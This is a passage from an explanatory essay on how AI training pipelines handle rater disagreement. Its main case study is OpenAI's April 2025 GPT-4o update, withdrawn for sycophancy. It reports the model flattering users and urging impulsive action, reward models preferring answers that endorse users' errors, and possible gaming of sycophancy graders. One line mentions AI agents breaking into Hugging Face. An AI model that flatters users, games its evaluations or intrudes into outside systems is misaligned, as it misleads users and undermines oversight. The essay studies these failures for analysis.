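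Most documented pipelines use majorities or agreement filters like these rather than cross-group thresholds. The proposal to train AI note writers on predicted Community Notes scores is an exception. An agreement filter counts how many raters agree, regardless of who they are, so it can override a small group as Louisiana's ten-to-two verdicts did.

The findings about partisan vetoes on X therefore do not apply directly to language model training, but both settings involve a trade-off between suppression and pollution, and in both it is hard to notice what the rule has blocked. The stakes per item also differ, because withholding a note affects one post, whereas a reward model applies what it has learned to answers that nobody has rated.

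### What pipelines do about disagreement

According to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF ratings reflect real preferences, reward models usually learn to predict the majority label, and developers filter out or give less weight to items with high disagreement. Published examples differ in what they filter and whose agreement they require.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the preferred output. It had already removed another 23% because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific. The annotators, a small group of PhD students, reached an agreement score of 0.701, where 1 is perfect. If the project calculated that score after removing the disputed samples, the removal raised it.

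*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that a project can raise its agreement score by removing dissenting annotators or their labels, so a high score may be poor evidence of the data's quality.

Some developers filter ratings by the strength of the rater's preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better", after finding that people often reversed their milder preferences when asked again.

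*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which preference labels to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. When a single older reward model made the decisions, those figures were 69% and 57%. This is good evidence that the method finds labels most people would reject, but it does not show whether the original label was a mistake or an accurate judgment that most people disagree with.

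Developers can also screen the raters. Coyne says OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained with human feedback, partly by how well they agreed with the company's researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. The same year, Anthropic banned a few raters whose work was very poor but did not select raters by agreement. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Both companies may have changed their methods since.

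Screening out dissenting raters can suppress more disagreement than filtering out disputed pairs. A filter discards a dissenter's rating on one pair, but dismissing the dissenter also prevents them from rating later pairs, so any disagreement they would have expressed there is never recorded.

### What the ratings are for

Whether OpenAI's screening was a mistake depends on what the company wanted from its raters. Coyne distinguishes three purposes that raters can serve. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they help establish a fact or a community's opinion that the designers do not already know. Under *authority*, they decide on the public's behalf, and their decision counts because of whom they represent.

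| Purpose | Example | Whom to recruit | How to treat a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | How excited the chatbot should sound | People who judge as the designers would | As noise, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether a medication dose is correct | People with relevant knowledge | One combined label may be enough |
| Evidence about community standards | Whether repeating a song's lyrics is offensive | A representative sample | Record what share holds each view |
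| Authority | Whether to take a stance on a political controversy | A random, representative group | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", so selecting raters who agreed with them made sense. The same screening would defeat the purpose of a project that claimed to represent the public. Coyne warns that a company can mislead people by mixing the two purposes, crediting its model's behaviour to the public or to experts while keeping control of the result.

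Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different qualities, because asking which answer is "better" mixes tone, accuracy and political judgment. Separate pipelines would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts, but they would show whether the three dissenters in the example objected to an error or to the style.

Coyne's advice on facts is the weak point. Coyne defends a single combined label with reasoning like Condorcet's, which works only if raters are more likely to be right than wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which the typical rater was usually wrong under the two most extreme mixes of common and rare cases, and combining more judgments raised the error rate. In the 7–3 example, a single rater would be wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three 78% and a majority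 of five 84%. Recruiting people with relevant knowledge, as Coyne suggests, would help more than recruiting more people.

Another difficulty is that a political controversy may also involve a fact. As an example of a question for authority, Coyne asks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The public may legitimately help decide when a chatbot should decline, but its opinion doesn't change who won.

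### Disagreement about values

Much of the disagreement in training data is over questions with no correct answer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers about gender on five-point scales. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. Men tended to rate the same answers as less toxic than women did.

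The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. An AI judge scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

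Requiring full agreement did worst by far, but this may be partly due to a lack of data. If raters differed on 85% of the answers, only about 260 were left to train on. The result for averaging is more informative, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer yet did almost as well as keeping every rating. Averaging a mild and a severe rating gives something in between, whereas a majority vote discards one of them. The experiment measured only how toxic the answers were, so it does not show that keeping every rating makes a model more accurate.

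Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three saw the post as harmful but disagreed about whether it was hate speech or offensive. If disagreements were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, this pair would account for no more than a third.

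HateXplain also records which words each person highlighted to justify a label. People who chose different labels for these posts highlighted much the same words as people who chose the same label, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. This makes careless reading less likely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Those who disagreed seem to have noticed the same language but drawn the line between offence and hatred in different places.

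A classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. A 2–1 vote on what counts as hateful is a poor standard of correctness, so the classifier was not necessarily wrong about the other 42%. Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier on the proportion of votes for each label. It was no more accurate on disputed posts, but its average confidence when it was wrong about hateful and offensive posts was 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the first classifier.

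The HateXplain results suggest that a pipeline could use split ratings as a warning that a question is contested, even when it cannot resolve the question. These results come from classifiers, however, and may not transfer to reward models.

### When both answers are acceptable

Asking people to choose between two answers can make them seem to disagree when they would accept both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three AI answers to a question was acceptable. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 questions. On 85 (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so a pipeline that kept only the most popular one would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

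The researchers attribute this to Malaysia's different cultural and historical perspectives. For example, people might accept 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, as the year the country became independent.

The 79% figure is weak evidence for that explanation. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have had majority support on about 80% of the questions. The result mainly shows that people often find several answers acceptable. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives, but they come from only 20 people.

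Raters can also seem to agree because they were never offered the answers they might have preferred. Earlier datasets had begun to record who disagreed with whom. DICES, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, included raters' demographic details alongside their judgments of chatbot safety. PRISM, released in 2024, included 1,500 people from 75 countries, but each participant rated their own conversations, so the dataset cannot show how a group would split over the same answer.

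Researchers at Meta designed the Community Alignment dataset to fill both gaps. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that it contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For more than 2,500 of the prompts, at least ten people rated the same answers, and 44% of the ratings include a written explanation.

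Before collecting the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries about answers written to reflect different values, then compared the results with the usual answers of 21 language models. The models' answers in English matched the values of only 41% of the people. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, at least one reflected traditional values just 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

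If a developer offers raters two answers with the same outlook, even a unanimous vote is little evidence of whether people share that outlook. It is also little evidence that the chosen answer is factually correct, since both answers may be wrong. Researchers could use Community Alignment's overlapping ratings to test cross-group rules on AI answers, but not to determine which side of a factual dispute was right, because its raters were expressing preferences.

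### Careless and unstable ratings

Some splits arise because raters have no settled opinion, not because they differ in values or knowledge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their own comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, and 59% when their original preference had been slight.

Inconsistency on this scale could produce many splits by itself. Suppose everyone has the same underlying preference and picks the better answer 80% of the time. Each person would then repeat a choice 68% of the time, as in the study. Ten such people would split 7–3 or more evenly on about a third of all pairs. An 80% agreement rule would discard those pairs, and the minority would usually have been wrong.

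Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme examples in existing data. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harmful requests, one person rated the harm of two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants had changed their score for an identical exchange by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, four a mistake in doing the task, and one a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers selected these cases for inconsistency and classified them themselves, so the counts do not measure what share of all ratings is meaningless.

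Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points higher on average. A developer who discarded inconsistent raters would therefore get a stricter model as well as a less noisy one.

The stricter verdicts were not necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, so the method may favour harsh raters over thoughtful ones. A fair test would compare it with removing the same number of raters at random, as with the most active raters on X. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

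Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal which choices were careless. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected when asking for the justification. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the appearance of Venus in the morning sky. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

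The participants saw only one answer at that point and had no reason to expect a trick, so some may have noticed it without saying anything. Their original choices may also have been sound. But the experiment suggests that a confident explanation is weak evidence that a dissenting rater has checked the facts.

Bad labels are also hard to detect after training. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Errors on close pairs did the most damage. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the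 largest gaps left it mostly intact.

Developers have a defensible reason to filter out close pairs, because one careless rater can do the most harm there. But they also have a reason to check those pairs more carefully, because a correct label on a close pair is probably more useful than another label on an easy one.

### When raters prefer the wrong answer

Filtering for agreement cannot remove an error that most raters share. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex AI answers were and asked people to judge their quality and errors. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies, and people preferred more assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted their judgments of whether an answer contained errors. The study used models that are now old, but its findings are about human raters.

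Factors other than confidence can also mislead raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people who are tired or unable to assess an answer may choose the longer one, and that people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If ten raters all rely on length, their agreement will look like reliable data.

Flattery has a similar effect. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score.

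A language model then wrote several answers to each question, and the one with the highest reward was selected. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to endorse the mistake on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and more likely to correct it on the rest.

These tests measured reward models rather than people, and a reward model can pick up biases that its raters did not have. Shapira and colleagues cite separate evidence that people prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. They suggest that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the question. They have not tested this, but giving the same answers to other raters would be an easy way to do so. Such a bias can reach a widely used product, as it did in OpenAI's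 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew for excessive flattery.

### How often is the minority right?

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how often the minority is right when human raters split over an AI answer. The closest evidence compares ordinary raters with experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts compared the same pairs of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs.

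The experts were also stating preferences, and two experts rating the same pair disagreed about half the time. Only if the experts were always right would these all be errors that an agreement filter applied to the crowdworkers would have let through. Chance could also produce a figure this large. If all four people had identical tastes and each picked the better answer 80% of the time, the two groups would choose opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous.

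The reversals did not change the ranking of the six AI models in the dataset, because errors in different directions largely cancelled out. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, so a stable ranking does little to show that its training data is reliable. Replacing people with AI judges may not help, since the three Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about four to seven percentage points.

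A better measurement exists for votes among AI answers. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), researchers had three language models answer 150 questions 16 times each and took the most common answer. It was correct 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the other responses in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the remaining cases, none of the 16 responses was correct, so no rule for choosing among them could have found the correct answer.

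The 43% covers only cases where the majority was wrong, and it counts a correct answer even if just one of the 16 responses gave it, so it is not the chance that a minority is right. Across all questions, the majority was wrong and a minority right only about 9% of the time. Human raters also make different mistakes than repeated samples from one model do, so the figure for them could be much higher or lower.

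Researchers could measure how often the minority in a split rating is right by using factual questions like those Shapira and colleagues used. For each question, ten people would compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. The researchers would then count the splits in which the smaller side chose the correct answer, reporting 6–4 splits separately from 9–1 splits.

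## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users had liked this version in small tests, but some of the company's expert testers had misgivings. OpenAI had no formal rule for weighing users' preferences against testers' concerns, and it followed the users' preferences.

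Much of the public record comes from OpenAI, which published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The blogger Willison (2025) criticised the first as "relatively thin". Some details come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

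### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April he was also admitting that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. ChatGPT told one user that a joke plan for a cafe serving soggy cereal had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

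Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The previous version, from late March, had a milder form of the same problem. Altman said "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not roll back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

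### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

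OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first account, OpenAI had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

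Thumbs data usually come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expected the bias toward agreement to be strongest in that situation. The GPT-4o episode fits their prediction but does not test it, because so much else changed in the same update.

### What the checks could detect

Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran fixed tests on it, had experts try it, and gave it to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of people using the existing version (an A/B test).

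| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good | None described |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidate versions | Yes |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it | None described |
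| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off | None described |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | OpenAI had none in its release process | |

The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting them. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and testing, so the test could not reveal the flattery that training had introduced.

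An A/B test is also a poor way to detect rare but serious harm. After a later release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a sample of conversations. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if the new version harmed all seven, the average satisfaction score would hardly change.

The expert testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy. They could notice that an answer was pleasing and still think it was wrong for the model to give it.

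### How OpenAI weighed the warnings

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. A week later it called this "the wrong call", saying that its job was to interpret user feedback correctly and that the testers had noticed something its measurements missed.

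It is less clear how specific their warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found this version too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the newspaper's account is right, managers had a more definite warning than "slightly off", and could have checked it by giving the old and new models the same set of bad ideas to assess.

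In practice, OpenAI released an update if its measured results were good and it had failed no blocking safety test. Testers could object, but nobody had decided in advance how many objections, or how serious, would delay a launch. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against favourable results on its main measures. One of these was how many users came back each day or week, and four employees said this version did well on it.

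Caution should have been easier for OpenAI than for X, because holding back an update leaves users with a model they already have, whereas withholding an accurate note leaves a false post uncorrected. Still, delaying an update makes users wait longer for real improvements and may let competitors get ahead.

### Rules that might have caught it

A cross-group rule requiring approval from a majority of users and a majority of expert testers might well have let the update through, because OpenAI says only that "some" testers had doubts. Requiring fewer objections to trigger a warning would have been more likely to stop the update, but would also have caused more false alarms.

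Suppose ten testers try each update. Each independently has a 30% chance of raising a concern about a bad update and a 10% chance of raising one about a good update.

| Warnings needed to hold a release | Bad updates held | Good updates held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 65% |
| 2 | 85% | 26% |
| 3 | 62% | 7% |
| 6 (a majority) | 5% | 0.01% |

Requiring a majority almost eliminates false alarms, but it also makes the testers nearly useless against a fault that most of them miss. If one update in 20 is bad, and releasing it does ten times as much damage as needlessly holding a good one, the best rule is to hold any update that draws at least three warnings. Under those conditions, holding every update that draws even one warning would be worse than ignoring the testers. If a bad release does a hundred times as much damage as a needless hold, one warning should be enough. These calculations assume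 that the company finds the fault during the hold, which is more likely if it investigates the specific complaint than if it merely waits.

The real numbers could be quite different. Testers who talk to one another do not raise concerns independently, and people may flag fewer problems once a flag can stop a launch, as the Dutch radiologists flagged fewer women when every flag led to a recall. OpenAI has not said how many people tested the April update or how many objected.

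A dedicated sycophancy test would not have relied on anyone's intuition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what such a test would have shown. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version. Even if the score had been poor, OpenAI would have needed a cut-off to judge it against, and the version already in use might have failed too.

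### The problem of hindsight

The testers' warning looks wise because the update failed. Whether OpenAI should routinely act on such warnings depends on how often testers have said that a model felt off when it was fine. OpenAI has not published that figure, or how often testers approved an update that later caused trouble.

OpenAI's release history puts a rough upper limit on the number of false alarms. By 2 May 2025, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If that count includes the March and April versions, three remain. Even if testers had wrongly objected to all three, a rule that delayed a release after any warning would have caused only three false alarms. If each delay lasted a week, avoiding the April release seems well worth three weeks of delay. However, the limit does not cover smaller updates or candidate versions that OpenAI never released.

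*Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a commentary on the episode, points out that a company can more easily foresee the harm from specific dangerous information than from a change in a model's tone. This is a fair defence of the managers who heard only that the model felt slightly off, but a weaker one of the failure to test for sycophancy, since a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and the behaviour was against OpenAI's own rules for the model. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* is harsher, arguing that the company failed to test for one of the most likely failures and then ignored the experts who noticed it.

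### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its second account, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could now block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try models earlier and publish known limitations with each update.

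OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-5 in August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both sets of scores, part of the improvement may reflect a model that had learned to satisfy the grader. The less sycophantic model was also less popular with some users, who complained that it was colder.

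In October, OpenAI added two more tests, one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for conversations with people showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of the default model, tested retrospectively, met the company's rules in only 51% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of the mental-health cases. An updated model scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model's low scores do not represent ordinary conversations. But they show that OpenAI had again launched a model before it had a test for an important weakness, although this time it had acknowledged the gap at launch.

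The next release, GPT-5.1, was a harder test of the promise about blocking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says that both new tests, for emotional reliance and mental health, were now part of the review before each launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*, the Instant model's score fell from 0.986 to 0.945 on emotional reliance and from 0.944 to 0.883 on mental health. Its failure rate on these deliberately difficult conversations roughly quadrupled on the first test and doubled on the second. Early tests with users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance but a slight improvement on mental health, both with low statistical confidence.

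OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that the declines were slight and that it still did better than the August version. That may have been reasonable, since the tests exaggerate how often such failures occur. But the addendum includes no score that would have stopped the launch, no sycophancy score, and no findings from hands-on testing. Outsiders can see that the company measured and disclosed the problem, but they cannot tell whether the people who test models by hand have gained any power to delay a release.

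Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, weeks before the GPT-5.1 release, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

Later system cards continue to compare fixed tests with trials on real users. In March 2026, OpenAI said that user trials of GPT-5.3 Instant had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and that it would investigate why the trials differed from its offline results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a decline on emotional reliance that was not statistically significant, and no increase in bad responses in user trials before launch. It lists no sycophancy score among its safety tests.

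By September 2026, OpenAI did have one kind of behavioural test that could explicitly block a model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. OpenAI introduced these evaluations, along with tighter security, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evaluations are mainly meant to catch agents that might act dangerously on their own, which is a different problem from a chatbot that a few testers find too flattering.

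## Methods for telling a correct minority from a mistaken one

OpenAI released the update before it learned that its doubtful testers were right. Their votes alone could not have shown this earlier, because three objections out of ten look the same whether or not the objectors are right. Methods for recognising a correct minority therefore combine the vote count with other information, such as the raters' records on other items, their forecasts of how others will vote, or the evidence behind their judgments.

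### Learning who is reliable from patterns of agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Their method starts by treating the majority's answer to each question as correct and counting how often each rater departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and uses the new answers to update the error rates. These two steps repeat until the results stop changing. The full version keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so someone who often calls harmless posts hateful, but never calls hateful posts harmless, still counts as reliable when they call a post harmless.

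The method works because good raters agree with one another more often than poor ones do. Suppose five people judge which of two answers is correct on many questions. Two of them are right 90% of the time, the other three are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two good raters will agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), a good and a weak rater on 58%, and two weak raters on 52%. For any two raters with accuracies *p* and *q*, the agreement rate *A* satisfies

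2*A* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

With three or more raters who do better than chance, these equations are enough to work out everyone's accuracy.

Each vote gets a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rater's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 for a good rater, who is right 90% of the time, and 0.41 for a weak one, who is right 60% of the time. If the two good raters choose one answer and the three weak raters choose the other, the minority wins by 4.39 to 1.22. The odds that the minority is right are 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. Over many questions, a simple majority of the five would be right 88% of the time, slightly less often than one good rater alone. The weighted vote would be right 93% of the time.

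The method fails when raters share a bias. Suppose the three weak raters always choose the longer answer, which is correct 60% of the time. Because they vote together, they are always the majority, and the first step estimates their error rate as zero. The good raters agree with them on 58% of questions, so the method estimates the good raters' accuracy at 58%. The next round produces the same numbers, so the method stops and follows the three weak raters on every question. It is right 60% of the time, and adding more questions doesn't help.

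In this example, the good raters agree with each other on 82% of questions. If they really were right only 58% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 51%. Comparing the two rates would show that the raters' errors were not independent, but the votes alone would not reveal which group shared a bias.

Even without such a bias, the extra calculation may not be worthwhile. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a simple majority of 10 to 20 fairly good raters did better than Dawid and Skene's method.

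### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Party loyalty is a shared bias of this kind, so methods designed for Community Notes first subtract its estimated effect. *Auditing the Auditors* proposes doing so in two stages. The first stage fits X's usual model, which predicts each person's rating of each note. The difference between the actual and predicted rating is the residual. The second stage fits the model again, weighting each person's ratings by

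weight = 1 / (average squared residual for that rater)

People who often disagree with the final outcome keep their influence as long as the model predicts their ratings well, so they gain nothing by guessing the outcome, unlike contributors trying to raise their Rating Impact.

The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024 by predicting each week's ratings from earlier ones. Its average error was 5.73% lower than the standard model's and its median error was 27.99% lower, so typical errors shrank much more than large ones. They also proved that these weights give the most precise helpfulness scores of any weights if people rate honestly and make independent errors. The paper's evidence of conformity gives some reason to doubt that people rate honestly.

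The main objection is that a rater can be consistently wrong. Someone who marks every note "Helpful" is perfectly predictable, as is someone who always votes with their party. If a loyal partisan's residuals are typically 0.1 and a thoughtful moderate's are 0.4, each of the partisan's ratings counts 16 times as much. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) tested a close variant on X's data in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* and found that raters with more extreme viewpoints received much higher weights. The improvement in prediction does not resolve this objection, because a method can predict partisan ratings very well without identifying which notes are accurate.

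### Weighting raters by how well they track quality

Goyal and colleagues instead add a sensitivity number for each rater to X's formula:

predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + (rater sensitivity × note helpfulness) + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

X's current model is the special case in which everyone's sensitivity is 1. To estimate a person's sensitivity, the method subtracts the parts of their ratings that leniency and viewpoint explain, then measures how strongly the rest rises and falls with the notes' helpfulness scores. People who vote purely by party, at random or always the same way get low sensitivities. New raters' sensitivities start near 1 and move away only as they rate more notes.

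The researchers fitted this model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. Most people's influence stayed close to the normal value of 1, while the lowest 1% had less than half that much and the highest 1% had at least 1.45 times as much. Sensitivity seems to be a stable trait. When the researchers made a simple estimate of sensitivity from each half of a person's ratings, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50. Sensitivity was almost unrelated to how extreme a person's viewpoint was (−0.075), so the method largely avoids the problem with weighting by residuals.

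Goyal and colleagues' method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than X's model to reach the same accuracy. In simulated attacks, where groups voted down good notes from the other side, the notes' scores moved 8–39% less. However, "accuracy" in the first test means closeness to the method's own later score, so, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, the test would not detect a method that settled quickly on the wrong answer. They therefore also simulated notes whose true quality they set. With 30% bad raters, the error in the estimated quality fell from 0.194 to 0.143. But the good raters all responded to true quality, so the simulation did not test what happens when conscientious people share a mistake.

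Goyal and colleagues argue that an expert who spots a flaw most people miss will gain influence once later ratings confirm the expert's view. But if the others never change their minds, the expert's correct dissent counts as a failure to track quality.

The method would also help notes with few ratings more than deadlocked ones. In the earlier example, everyone in camp A and four of the ten raters in camp B found the note helpful. Even if those four had sensitivities of 1.21, higher than about 90% of raters, and the six who objected had sensitivities of 0.79, lower than about 90%, the effect would be roughly that of five approvals out of ten, short of the seven that X's algorithm requires.

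### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The methods described so far all need a record of how each person rated other items. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed one that can work on a single question. Each person gives an answer and forecasts what share of the others will give each answer. The method chooses the answer that is more common than people forecast.

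The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes because it is a large, famous city. Those who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg and expected most people to get it wrong. Asking people how confident they were did not help identify the correct answer, because the two groups were about equally confident.

To explain why the method works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. It isn't, and 60% say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in. Suppose they initially consider the two worlds equally likely and treat their own answer as evidence:

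- Someone who says yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. Their forecast of the "yes" vote is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.
- Someone who says no puts the chance at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. Their forecast is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

The average forecast for "yes" is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins with 40% of the vote.

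The result depends on people knowing roughly how the vote would go if each answer were true, and on an answer getting more votes when it is true than when it is false. It also depends on somebody having the relevant evidence. If the whole crowd has the same misleading information, the method will choose the answer that best fits that information.

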